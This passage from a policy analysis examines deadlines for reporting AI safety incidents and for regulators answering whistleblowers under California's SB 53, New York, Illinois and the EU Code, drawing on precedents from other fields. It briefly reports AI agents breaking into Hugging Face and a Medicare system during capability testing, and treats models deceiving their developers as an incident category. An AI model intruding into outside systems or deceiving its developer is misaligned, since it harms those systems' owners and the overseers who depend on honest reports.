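If one person works 220 days a year, strict screening requires about five investigators and investigating everything requires about 36. Screening might take half a day per report, which adds 200 staff-days, or roughly one more person. Compared with strict screening, loose screening takes about 530 extra staff-days for each additional serious case it finds, and investigating everything takes 1,730.

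Spending 530 staff-days to find a serious case probably isn't worthwhile if the violation is a late publication, but it almost certainly is if a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An authority could screen most reports strictly and those about a possible catastrophe more loosely. Whistleblowers would learn to mention catastrophes, so staff would have to ask what exactly could go wrong and how the sender knows.

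The example makes the authority's task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that every investigation discovers the truth and that the number of reports stays the same whatever the rule. A real authority also would not know how many serious cases it had missed. It could investigate a random sample of the reports it rejected, but with strict screening only four of the 346 rejected reports are serious, so a sample of 20 would include any of them only about a fifth of the time.

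Keeping the rejected reports would take fewer resources. If staff dismissed the engineer's message as a filing mistake, and a colleague reported six months later that the same company had reused scores for another model, a search of old reports would connect the two. Together, they might justify an investigation that neither would have justified alone.

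## When an investigation deadline should start

If the Attorney General's staff dismiss the engineer's message in April and reopen the matter in October because of a colleague's report, the state will have known about the skipped test for six months by then. Whether this delay has any legal effect depends on which deadlines were running.

Three kinds of deadline could apply to a violation. A **notification deadline** limits how long a developer may wait before reporting an incident to the authorities. A **response deadline** limits how long an authority may take to answer a report or finish investigating it. A **limitation period** limits how long a state has to penalise the violation. A developer that misses a notification deadline has broken the law, and a state that lets a limitation period expire can no longer impose a penalty. It is much less clear what should happen when an authority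 misses a response deadline.

Probably only the limitation period applies to the engineer's report, since the company has no incident to report and SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond. SB 53 has no limitation period of its own, but California's Code of Civil Procedure generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. If a court applied that rule and counted from the model's release, the Attorney General could lose the chance to seek the penalty before anyone read the report. He would have four years to sue over an unfair business practice.

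### Five possible starting events

Suppose the company released the untested model on 1 March, and a law gave the authority six months to finish an investigation. The table shows when those six months would end, depending on which event started them.

| Starting event | Date | Deadline ends | Who knows the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model without the test | 1 March | 1 September | Everyone, for a public release |
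| The engineer reports the gap inside the company | 24 March | 24 September | The engineer and the company |
| The company's compliance team confirms that no new results exist | 7 April | 7 October | The company |
| The engineer reports to the Attorney General | 20 April | 20 October | The engineer and the authority |
| The authority finds that the company broke its framework | 30 November | 30 May of the next year | The authority |

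The earliest and latest deadlines are about nine months apart, although the authority has six months in every row.

Limitation periods often start with the violation, because a company should eventually be able to stop worrying about its past conduct. But an investigation deadline that started with the violation could expire before the authority learned of it. If the engineer had not looked for the test results until October, the authority's six months would already have been over.

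Starting the deadline when someone reports internally has a similar defect, because the company need not pass the report on. An internal report is a better starting point for the company's own duties, such as the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. Notification deadlines can sensibly start when the company becomes aware of a problem, because it cannot report what it does not know, but an outsider will struggle to prove when that happened. A confirmed finding comes at the end of an investigation, so it cannot speed the investigation up, but it could start a deadline for deciding whether to sue.

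The deadline for the investigation itself can realistically start either when the authority first receives a report or when its staff later make a decision, such as judging the report credible.

### How long developers have to notify

Summaries of AI laws often give a deadline's length but not the event that starts it. For example, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison for businesses, lists 15 days for California and 72 hours for New York and Illinois without a starting event. The wording quoted below comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the enacted text of SB 315), and the EU Code of Practice as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

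| Rule | Time allowed | Starting words |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "of discovering the critical safety incident" |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | "from a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred |
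| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | When signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" |

New York and Illinois share California's 24-hour deadline for warning a suitable authority, such as the police, about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Even legislators' staff can confuse the date of an incident with the date of its discovery. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives developers 15 days from "the incident" in its synopsis, but 15 days from discovering it in its detailed account. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been late under either rule. The deadline would have been 3 July under the synopsis, 15 days after OpenAI's model got in, or about 27 August under the enacted text, which counts from discovery, 15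 days after OpenAI's staff had documented the intrusion.

The word "discovering" could mean either noticing what a model did or concluding that the event meets the legal definition of an incident. The difference matters most when a model deceives its developer, because such an event counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and experts could debate that for weeks. SB 53 lets a developer amend its first report, which suggests that legislators expected companies to report before they understood everything.

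New York's wording is stricter but ambiguous about when the deadline starts. Suppose a developer learns enough on Monday to believe that an incident has occurred, and its managers formally determine this on Friday. The report is due on Thursday if the deadline runs from when the developer learned the facts, but the following Monday if it runs from the determination. The act joins the two rules with "or" and does not specify which one prevails. The New York State Senate's announcement of the act, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes developers as required to report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which favours the Thursday deadline. Illinois avoided the ambiguity by leaving out the determination.

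The EU Code sets the number of days by the type of harm. Signatories have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They may exceed these times only in exceptional circumstances. The Code starts the count when a developer learns of its model's involvement, which suits AI well because the developer may have read about an attack in the news days earlier.

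None of these texts defines whose knowledge counts as the company's. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. An engineer who tells her manager about an incident may therefore start the deadline, even if the manager tells nobody else. The argument is strongest in Illinois, where the deadline depends on the facts the company has learned rather than on what its managers conclude. A dated internal report could prove that the company notified the state too late.

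### Does any AI law give the regulator a date?

None of the three state laws sets a deadline for an authority to answer a report or to start or finish any action on it. Even the duty to review developers' incident reports has no deadline. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear what consequences, if any, reports under SB 53 will have.

California, New York and Illinois must publish annual summaries on fixed dates. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report due every 1 January from 2027. New York's first report is due at the start of 2028 and Illinois's a year later. These summaries must cover the incidents officials have reviewed since the previous one, so they could omit an incident report that nobody had opened.

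Federal proposals do not appear to fill the gap. The 180-day limit in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act applies only to retaliation complaints. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two other bills, neither of which, as described, sets a deadline for investigators. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a testing framework and a voluntary incident-reporting system, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

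The closest thing to a response deadline in AI regulation is a commitment by the European AI Office. Pingen writes that the Office should confirm receipt of a whistleblower's report within seven working days and give feedback on what it is doing within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The Office does not promise to finish an investigation by any date. The European Commission's page about the whistleblower tool does not mention these time limits.

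The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had made a similar request in a statement published with the final Code. They recommended that whistleblowers who report to the AI Office have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including "response timelines". They did not discuss which event should start those timelines. No legislator, regulator or campaign group appears to have proposed starting an AI regulator's deadline for finishing an investigation at the first report, so the case for such a rule has to rest on general arguments and experience in other fields.

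### The Hugging Face dates

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and announced this the next day.

The RAISE Act and SB 315 did not apply, because both take effect on 1 January 2027. Any 72-hour deadline is therefore hypothetical.

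SB 53 was in force, but it is uncertain whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident. There are no public reports that it injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of $1 billion. It could still qualify under the category for models that deceive their own developer. Common Dreams quotes OpenAI's statement that the company was testing the models "on a benchmark of cyber capabilities", so the act's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests.

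The EU's five-day rule fits best. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. One of the models was an unreleased prototype, but the Code covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. However, the Code is voluntary, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's underlying duties until August.

| Starting date | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
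|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, the intrusion begins | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 13 July, the intrusion ends | 16 July | 18 July | 28 July |
| 16 July, Hugging Face discloses it | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| 20 July, OpenAI attributes it to its agents | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

These are plain calendar counts. Some legal systems extend a deadline that falls on a weekend, as 25 July did.

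A 72-hour deadline that started with the intrusion would have ended on 14 July, six days before OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI could have met it only by accident. If the deadline started when OpenAI made the connection, its public announcement on 21 July was early enough under all three rules, although a public statement does not replace a report to the authorities.

It is harder to determine whether OpenAI should have known before 20 July. Under the Code, the five days start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so Hugging Face's disclosure alone would not have started them. The deadlines in New York and Illinois could start earlier because they use a reasonable-belief test. If, hypothetically, an OpenAI employee had noticed on 17 July that the attack matched one of the company's tests, the 72 hours might have ended on the day OpenAI attributed the attack. A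 regulator would need internal messages to establish whether that happened.

The authorities would have had little trouble meeting a deadline that started with the first public disclosure. California sued on 16 November, exactly four months after Hugging Face's announcement. But the state had a famous attack and an admission by the company as evidence, and investigators looking into a skipped test are unlikely to have either.

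### The case for the first report

The argument for starting the authority's deadline with the first report has four premises:

1. Delay is harmful.
2. The date of the first report is easy to prove.
3. Companies and officials can manipulate later dates.
4. A fixed date makes an authority's silence visible.

Delay can do harm. While the engineer's report goes uninvestigated, people keep using the untested model, the company may delete old messages as part of its routine, and the manager who reused the scores may take another job. California may also be losing part of the one year it has to sue.

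But evidence can grow as well as disappear. In April the authority has one engineer's account of one empty folder, and by October it may also have the colleague's report about another model. If it had to finish by a fixed date, it might close the case in September for lack of proof. The premise is therefore a good reason to start early, so that officials can at least secure the records, but a much weaker reason to require them to finish quickly.

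The date a hotline received a message is easy to prove, but it is harder to decide whether the message was a report. Suppose the engineer had written to the Attorney General in January that her company "rushes its releases", and in April described the missing test. If the January message counts as a report, the authority's deadline started before the company released the model. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how specific a report must be, and officials could call an inconvenient report too vague.

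A law could reduce this problem by defining a report as a message that names the company, describes an act or omission, and gives its approximate date. Staff could have a week to tell the sender what was missing, and if they didn't, the report would count as complete. Checking for these details requires much less judgement than deciding whether a report is credible.

Later start dates are easier to manipulate. If the deadline starts only when staff find a report credible, an overworked office can avoid it by leaving the report unread. If it starts when a company makes a "determination", the company's lawyers can advise managers not to make one. Officials may also decide late for honest reasons, such as needing an expert to explain why scores from an older model could not replace a new test.

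Companies could also manipulate the date of the first report. If a company escaped punishment when the authority missed its deadline, a guilty company could have a friend submit an unconvincing report as early as possible, so that the authority's time started before anyone had given it useful evidence. This would be pointless if a missed deadline did not benefit the company.

Without a deadline, an engineer who has heard nothing for five months does not know whether officials are collecting evidence or have lost her message. Once a deadline has passed, she knows she can reasonably complain or go to another authority, and legislators can count the overdue cases.

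However, the date of a report may help a company identify who wrote it. If the company learns that the Attorney General received a report on 20 April, it can check who opened the results folder in the weeks before. The risk is greatest when a company can use lateness as a defence, because it will then ask a court for proof of when the authority first heard of the matter. If only the whistleblower and an oversight body, such as a legislative auditor, can see the date, they can tell when the authority has not responded, and the company cannot use the date to identify her.

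The most serious objection is that the guilty can escape punishment if an investigation deadline expires. Four existing rules suggest that this risk depends mainly on the legal consequence of missing the deadline, and less on the event that starts it.

### Three months in the EU

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a national authority must generally acknowledge a report within seven days. It must give the whistleblower feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. Feedback means information about what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. An authority can satisfy this duty by explaining that it has opened an investigation, which might take years.

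If the authority takes no appropriate action in time, the whistleblower may go public and keep her protection. A tester in Paris who reported the skipped test to a national authority on 20 April and heard nothing could probably speak to a newspaper in late July and still be protected. The authority's failure doesn't help the company, because the authority can still investigate and fine it. But the authority risks a news report that it ignored her.

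Under this rule, a whistleblower who is told that her case is "under consideration" has to guess whether a court would call that appropriate action. If she reported to an authority, she also has to guess when the deadline started, because the Directive names a starting event only for a company's internal channel. There, the three months run from the acknowledgement of the report, or from the end of the seven days allowed for acknowledgement if none was sent. The possible starting dates differ by only about a week, but someone who speaks out a few days early could lose her protection, so she should count from the latest plausible date.

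It is also uncertain whether silence from the AI Office would have the same effect. The Directive's response times bind national authorities, but the Office has only adopted them voluntarily. A whistleblower would have a good argument that it does, because the Directive also protects reports to EU bodies. Still, the experts behind the Code's safety chapter were unsure enough to ask explicitly for "public disclosure options".

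### Sixty days under seal

The American False Claims Act, which provides the rewards for exposing health-care fraud, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. She files her complaint under seal, so the accused company does not hear of it at first. The Department of Justice then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case.

The 60 days start only when the government has received both the complaint and the material evidence the whistleblower holds, so a vague first message does not start the deadline. This addresses one of the main objections to counting from the first report, but it requires the whistleblower to collect evidence and, in practice, to hire a lawyer. An engineer who can say where the test results should be, but has copied nothing, might struggle to satisfy such a rule even though her information is excellent.

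The department can ask the court for more time if it shows good cause, and it often does. Many cases stay sealed for more than a year, and some for several, so the 60-day limit is a poor guide to how long an investigation takes. The limit still has some value because the department must explain the delay to a judge.

If the department declines to take over, the whistleblower may continue the case herself, so it can proceed even if officials were slow or uninterested. California would have to change SB 53 to copy this rule. It could more easily copy the seal, by forbidding officials to tell a company that a report exists, or when it arrived, until they have decided what to do. If California followed the federal system, this protection would be temporary, since courts normally unseal the complaint eventually, including the whistleblower's name.

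### One year to discipline a police officer

A California investigation deadline can let police officers who committed misconduct go unpunished. Section 3304(d) of the state's Government Code generally bars a public agency from punishing an officer for misconduct unless, within one year, it completes its investigation and notifies the officer of the proposed discipline. The year starts with the misconduct's "discovery by a person authorized to initiate an investigation."

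This wording led to a long dispute in San Francisco. In 2012 police investigators assisting with a federal corruption case found racist and homophobic text messages between officers. The department's disciplinary investigators obtained the messages only after the corruption trial ended in December 2014, and the police chief then tried to discipline the officers. A trial court ruled in 2015 that the year had already expired. In *Daugherty v. City and County of San Francisco* (2018), an appeals court disagreed, holding that the year started only when the disciplinary investigators received the messages. It also held that the criminal investigation had paused the deadline.

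If the one-year deadline had started when anyone in the police department first saw the messages, the officers would have escaped discipline for conduct that the department could prove. A rule that counted from the first report would have the same weakness. The actual rule starts the year when someone with the right authority learns of the conduct, but applying it took the parties until 2018. It could also reward an agency for keeping information from the people allowed to act on it.

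There is a reasonable argument for a strict limit in police cases, because an officer should not have to work for years under the threat of dismissal. That argument applies much less to a large AI developer, which has lawyers to handle a long investigation and can already rely on the limitation period. If California gave AI companies a defence like section 3304(d), a company could escape a penalty because the Attorney General had too few staff to finish the investigation in time.

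### *Gabelli v. SEC* and the limitation period

The SEC sued two managers of an investment fund in 2008 over trading that it said they had secretly permitted between 1999 and 2002. Federal law generally gives an agency five years from when a claim "first accrued" to seek a civil penalty. The SEC argued that for a hidden fraud, the five years should start when the agency discovered the fraud or reasonably could have.

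In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and held that the period starts with the fraud. Courts often let private victims count from discovery because people do not normally look for evidence that someone has cheated them. The SEC, however, exists partly to look for fraud, and it has subpoenas and paid informants. The Court also said it would be hard to decide when an agency "knows" something, since it has hundreds of employees in many offices and may refuse to disclose their internal discussions.

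The practical problem supports the premise that the date of a first report is easier to prove than the date of awareness. But the Court's five-year period starts on neither date, so a penalty can expire before any whistleblower comes forward, and an agency that receives a report in the fourth year has only the remaining time to act. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without its own limitation period, the same five-year rule would probably apply to its penalties.

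Legislators can write a different rule, as Congress did in the False Claims Act. The government can sue under that act within six years of the violation, or within three years of when the responsible official knew or should have known the relevant facts, but never more than ten years after the violation. This gives officials time to act on a late discovery while setting a final date for the company. One year is very little time to act on a violation that a company can hide in its internal results, so California could adopt a similar rule for SB 53, perhaps with shorter periods than the federal ones.

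### Staged deadlines, pauses and restarts

Legislators could set separate deadlines for different parts of an authority's work, pause a deadline for a good reason, or restart it when new evidence arrives.

| Design | What it solves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staged deadlines | Officials can respond quickly without finishing too early | They may meet each stage with an empty message |
| Pauses | The company cannot benefit from obstruction or a parallel case | A pause may never end |
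| Restarts | Important evidence can arrive late | Any small discovery may become an excuse for delay |

The EU Code sets staged deadlines for developers. A developer's initial report must include details such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events, but the root cause can be left for the final report. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems also let a provider start with an incomplete report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

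An authority's response could have stages too. For the engineer's report of 20 April, California might require an acknowledgement by 27 April, an assessment by 20 May, and a decision by 20 July on whether to investigate. If officials investigated, they would update her every three months but have no fixed deadline for finishing. If a one-year limitation period ran from the release on 1 March, they would have just over seven months after the July decision to gather evidence and sue.

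The first report would start all of these stages but would not force anyone to reach a conclusion on weak evidence. If officials missed a stage, they could owe the engineer and an oversight body an explanation, and she could gain the right to take her case to another authority without losing her protection. None of this would give the company a defence. The most likely failure is that busy officials would send a standard letter at each stage, so the law should require them to state what they had done since the previous stage.

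Pausing the deadline is fair when the delay is outside the authority's control. For example, Section 3304(d) stops the one-year period during a criminal investigation or prosecution over the same misconduct. An AI law could do the same while a company fights a subpoena in court. Otherwise, the company might withhold the biological test records until the deadline had passed. Each pause should end with a specific event, such as the court's ruling. The law could require officials who want more time for any other reason to ask a judge, as the Department of Justice does under the False Claims Act.

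**Restarts** need a higher threshold, because investigators nearly always find something new. California lets a police agency reopen a case after the year has passed if it discovers significant new evidence likely to affect the outcome. The evidence must also either have been impossible to find reasonably without extraordinary measures or have come from the officer's own response to the proposed discipline. An AI regulator could use a similar test. A second report that only repeated the engineer's account would not qualify, but the manager's chat message probably would if the company had concealed it.

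A colleague's report about reused scores for another model would describe a separate violation, with its own deadlines. It could also justify reopening the engineer's case, but the deadline for penalising the older violation would stay the same unless the law changed. If the colleague reported in October, the state would have about five months left before the anniversary of the first model's release. By the following April, it would probably be too late to penalise the company for that model, however good his evidence was.

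## How triggers and deadlines change what gets reported

Employees, their company and the Attorney General's staff may all time their reports to suit the rules. If a deadline starts with the first written warning, a manager may prefer to hear about problems in conversation. If the law rewards whoever reports first, an engineer may report that results are missing before checking whether they are on another server. If officials must finish every case within six months, they may close the hardest ones unresolved as the deadline approaches.

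Courts, auditors and investigators have documented most of these habits in other fields. For AI they are mostly predictions, because the laws are new and no AI regulator has an investigation deadline yet.

| Behaviour | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps concerns oral | General Motors staff took no notes at safety meetings | None about safety reports |
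| A company routes concerns through lawyers | Google, in a competition case | None about safety reports |
| A company avoids a formal conclusion | General Motors' late recall | Only predicted |
| An employee reports too early, to be first | Some laws reward it, but there is little proof that people do it | Unlikely while AI laws pay no awards |
| An employee waits for proof | The SEC has reduced an award because of delay | Only predicted |
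| A regulator downgrades or closes cases to meet its dates | Nursing-home complaints in Arizona | Only predicted |

### Keeping concerns off paper

American carmakers must tell the federal road-safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. General Motors began recalling cars in February 2014 over an ignition switch that could slip, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. It had known of trouble with the switch for about a decade, and it paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. He blamed a long series of individual and organisational failures rather than a cover-up. But in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect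 for almost two years.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and he criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default, and employees copied lawyers into messages that sought no real legal advice. Google also trains frontier models, but the ruling concerned competition law, and no public evidence shows that any frontier developer has treated safety reports this way. Employees sometimes avoid records too, as the disappearing Signal messages in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals show.

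Copying a lawyer on messages gives a company only limited protection. Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the state could still demand the biological results and ask the manager under oath whether he reused old scores. But the state would lose time arguing over which messages it may read. Companies also have honest reasons to consult lawyers, since whether a skipped test violates SB 53 is a legal question.

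SB 53 requires large developers to share covered employees' disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it hard to keep a formal report oral. Any pressure to keep a concern out of writing will probably come earlier, when a manager asks an engineer to talk things through before she files anything. She can send the manager a dated email afterwards recording what she said.

California's deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a company can also avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. A developer that reviews old runs, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare intrusion, takes on work and embarrassment that a careless developer avoids. A law could remove part of this advantage by also covering incidents a company should have discovered, though regulators would often struggle to prove that it should have.

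### Too early or too late

Under the False Claims Act, generally only the first whistleblower to file can pursue a particular fraud, and the SEC pays only for information it did not already have from someone else. Both rules give people a reason to hurry, but it is hard to say how many send half-checked reports as a result. An AI engineer in California lacks this financial reason to hurry because SB 53 offers no reward, but she might still report early to protect herself if she expects to lose her job.

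There is better evidence that people wait before reporting. In November 2015 the SEC awarded more than $325,000 to a former employee of an investment firm and said it would have paid more if he had come forward before leaving the firm. He may have feared for his job, as an AI engineer would.

She might also wait for colleagues to back her. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), an economic model of reporting in Britain's health service, assumes that the body receiving reports would expect to lose more than it gained by investigating all of them. In the model, the body accepts reports of violations grave enough for outsiders to verify and dismisses reports of trivial ones. For violations in between, colleagues' support helps it tell genuine reports from vexatious ones. These are assumptions rather than findings, but they fit the skipped test, which has hurt nobody and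 which outsiders cannot see. If the Attorney General's staff gave much weight to such support, the engineer would have reason to recruit colleagues before reporting. That would take time, and anyone she approached could tell the manager.

### Nursing homes under a deadline

American nursing homes offer unusually good evidence of how officials behave when complaints start a deadline. State agencies investigate the complaints under rules set by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). In the years auditors studied most closely, states had two days to begin an onsite investigation of "immediate jeopardy" complaints, the most serious category, and ten working days for "high priority" complaints. Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Home Complaints Up 33%, Some States Slow to Respond* (2017) describes these limits and reports that complaints grew by a third between 2011 and 2015,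 although occupancy fell slightly. About half of all complaints were serious enough to require a prompt visit, according to *A Few States Fell Short in Timely Investigation*, an audit by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

States carried out nearly all the required visits in those years, so the deadlines did not lead them to abandon serious complaints on a large scale. Many visits were late, however. HHS OIG's *States Continued To Fall Short in Meeting Required Timeframes* found that complaints rose from 45 per 1,000 residents in 2015 to 52 in 2018. Twenty-one states missed the federal target for high-priority complaints in every year from 2016 to 2018, and ten of them had missed it for eight years running. States blamed the number of complaints, difficulty sorting them and a lack of staff.

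Officials seem to have protected the most urgent cases at the expense of the next group. According to Skilled Nursing News' *OIG* (2019), late investigations of immediate jeopardy fell from 964 in 2017 to 670 in 2018, while late high-priority investigations rose from 5,305 to 6,540. In 2018, states were late for about 13% of the 5,245 immediate-jeopardy complaints they received and about 19% of the 33,974 high-priority complaints reported in McKnight's *CMS clarifies long-term care quality review in managed care models*. This is a sensible way to ration staff, but it means that how quickly officials investigate a complaint depends largely on its category.

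An office can therefore meet its deadlines by moving complaints to a lower-priority category. Arizona, one of the states criticised in the federal audits, did this. Its auditor general, Lindsey Perry, reported in 2022 that the state's health department had inappropriately moved 98% of its open high-priority complaints to lower categories, extending the response time from ten days to a year. The department also closed a high-priority complaint about the alleged neglect of a man who could not speak, 18 months after receiving it. It had not investigated the complaint, and the man had died by the time it was closed.

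The deadlines may still have done some good. *Nursing Homes*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that investigators confirmed serious complaints more often when they began on time. This may be because evidence disappears while a case waits, or because inspectors go first to the complaints that look strongest. Federal pressure can also reduce delays. McKnight's reports that CMS later told states to cut delays in immediate-jeopardy investigations by 25%, and 14 of the 17 states it scored did so, even though serious complaints were rising and the budget was flat.

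An AI regulator with three investigators would face the same temptation, because one difficult case could take up most of its year. But it would be far easier to supervise, since a state might receive only a few dozen insider reports about frontier developers each year, and a legislative auditor could read every one that staff had downgraded or closed. The law could also keep the original deadline running after a downgrade until a second official approved the change, so that nobody could gain time by relabelling a case.

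### When an investigation exposes the reporter

A regulator that meets all its deadlines can still discourage reports. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) analyse a game with three players. In the engineer's case, these would be the Attorney General, the manager who reused the scores and the engineer herself. The manager cannot see whether she has reported him, but he can see whether an investigation begins. He warns her in advance that he will end her career if one does.

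If the state investigates only when it receives a report, a manager's threat against an employee applies only if she speaks. If she believes the threat, she stays silent, no investigation begins, and he never has to carry it out, so he gives up almost nothing by intimidating her. The state receives no reports and may conclude that all is well. A rule that required an investigation after every credible report, and prohibited investigations otherwise, would let him silence her in this way.

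In the model, the remedy is to sometimes investigate without a report. The engineer is then no longer completely safe if she stays silent, so reporting adds less to her risk. The manager also has to carry out his threat more often, sometimes against people who obeyed him. This is a burden on him and makes the threat less credible.

An investigation is weaker evidence that someone reported if the state also investigates some unreported cases. Suppose someone reports in 10 of 100 similar situations. If the state investigates only those 10, an investigation proves that someone reported. If it also investigates 20% of the other 90, it adds 18 investigations, and the probability that a given investigation followed a report falls to 10/28, or about 36%. In general, if *q* is the chance of a report and *r* is the share of unreported cases that the state investigates anyway, the probability is *q*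 / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

| Chance of a report | No unprompted investigations | 10% of unreported cases | 20% of unreported cases | 50% of unreported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 83% | 67% |

Investigations opened without a report protect whistleblowers best when reports are rare. If a hotline succeeds and half of all problems produce a report, an investigation becomes strong evidence that an insider reported, and the state has to open more investigations without a report to protect whistleblowers equally well.

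In a small team, the probability that someone reported is also divided among the people who could have done it. If four people could have seen the empty folder and the manager suspects them equally, an investigation that proves someone reported makes each of them 25% likely to be the reporter. Under the 20% rule, and with a 10% chance that one of the four reports, that falls to about 9% each. A fair-minded manager could hardly dismiss anyone on a 9% chance, but a vindictive one might still stop giving that person interesting work.

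A fixed deadline makes it easier for a manager to guess when a report was made. If California had to open an investigation within 30 days of a credible report and opened one on 20 May, the manager would infer that the report had arrived no earlier than 20 April, even if officials kept its date secret. This inference would be less reliable if the state also opened investigations without a report.

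### The test in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested whether deniability makes people more willing to report. They worked with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people, and surveyed 2,245 workers from two of its plants by telephone, asking whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

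The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the system recorded each answer as given. In the "garbled" version, it kept every "yes" but changed about one in five "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" did not prove that someone had complained.

The researchers knew how often the system changed an answer, so they could estimate the share of workers who had actually answered yes. They subtracted 20 percentage points from the share of recorded yeses and divided the remainder by 0.8. For example, if the system had recorded 24% yeses, they would have estimated that about 5% of workers intended to report harassment.

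| Type of harassment | Reported in the ordinary survey | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The researchers also had some interviewers spend longer building rapport, and some not ask which team the worker belonged to. Neither change had a clear overall effect, so deniability seems to have mattered more than rapport or vaguer records.

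The increases could simply reflect confusion about the garbled survey. About 9% of the workers who took it answered at least one question about the procedure wrongly. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank but remained between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points. The interviewers also asked everyone another sensitive question without garbling, and the groups' answers did not differ, which suggests that the garbled version did not merely make workers trust the survey more.

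The experiment tests only part of the model. The researchers promised to share only aggregated results with senior management, so no answer could trigger an investigation of a particular supervisor. The study therefore doesn't show whether supervisors would threaten people less, or behave better, if investigations were garbled too. The researchers also could not check individual answers, and their analysis assumes that workers did not falsely report harassment.

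A regulator could run a similar survey at a frontier developer, asking whether staff know of a promised safety test that never took place. With 1,000 respondents, it would learn roughly how many do. Garbling works less well in a team of ten. Suppose the system picks exactly two of the ten people in advance and records both as "yes" regardless of their answers. If only the engineer truly answers "yes", there is an 80% chance that she is not one of the two, which makes the total three. The regulator then knows that at least one answer is real, but so does anyone who obtains the individual records, and they have only three names to consider. If each answer instead had its own 20% chance of being changed to "yes", garbling could have produced all three, which is safer for her but less useful to the regulator.

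### Random inspections

A state would have only about five large developers to supervise, so it could choose one at random each quarter and ask for the results of every test the developer had promised in its framework to run on its latest release. This would match the 20% rate in the model. At 20 staff-days each, four checks a year would take 80 staff-days, although a full investigation of a frontier developer would take far longer.

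In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may demand records merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. SB 53 does not create an inspection programme, but California's Attorney General has his own investigative powers and could probably use them to request records for the same purpose without announcing a suspicion.

The unprompted checks must look like the prompted ones. If the state normally asks for every promised test but then asks only for biological scores, the company will guess why. Officials could always request every test and look first at the one that interests them. They would also have to avoid telling the company that a check was routine, even to be polite.

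Inspections and complaints draw on the same staff. Minnesota's health department said it could not keep up with a dramatic rise in high-priority complaints, partly because it had increased its unannounced nursing-home inspections, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota nursing home complaint response times better in 2019*. An AI regulator with a strict deadline for responding to reports and none for random checks would probably drop the checks first, so a legislature that wanted both would have to fund the checks as well as the responses.

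From 2028, the yearly audits in Illinois will similarly protect whistleblowers from suspicion. Every large developer will be audited, so the manager will have no reason to suspect a report when an auditor asks for the biological results.

### Information escrow

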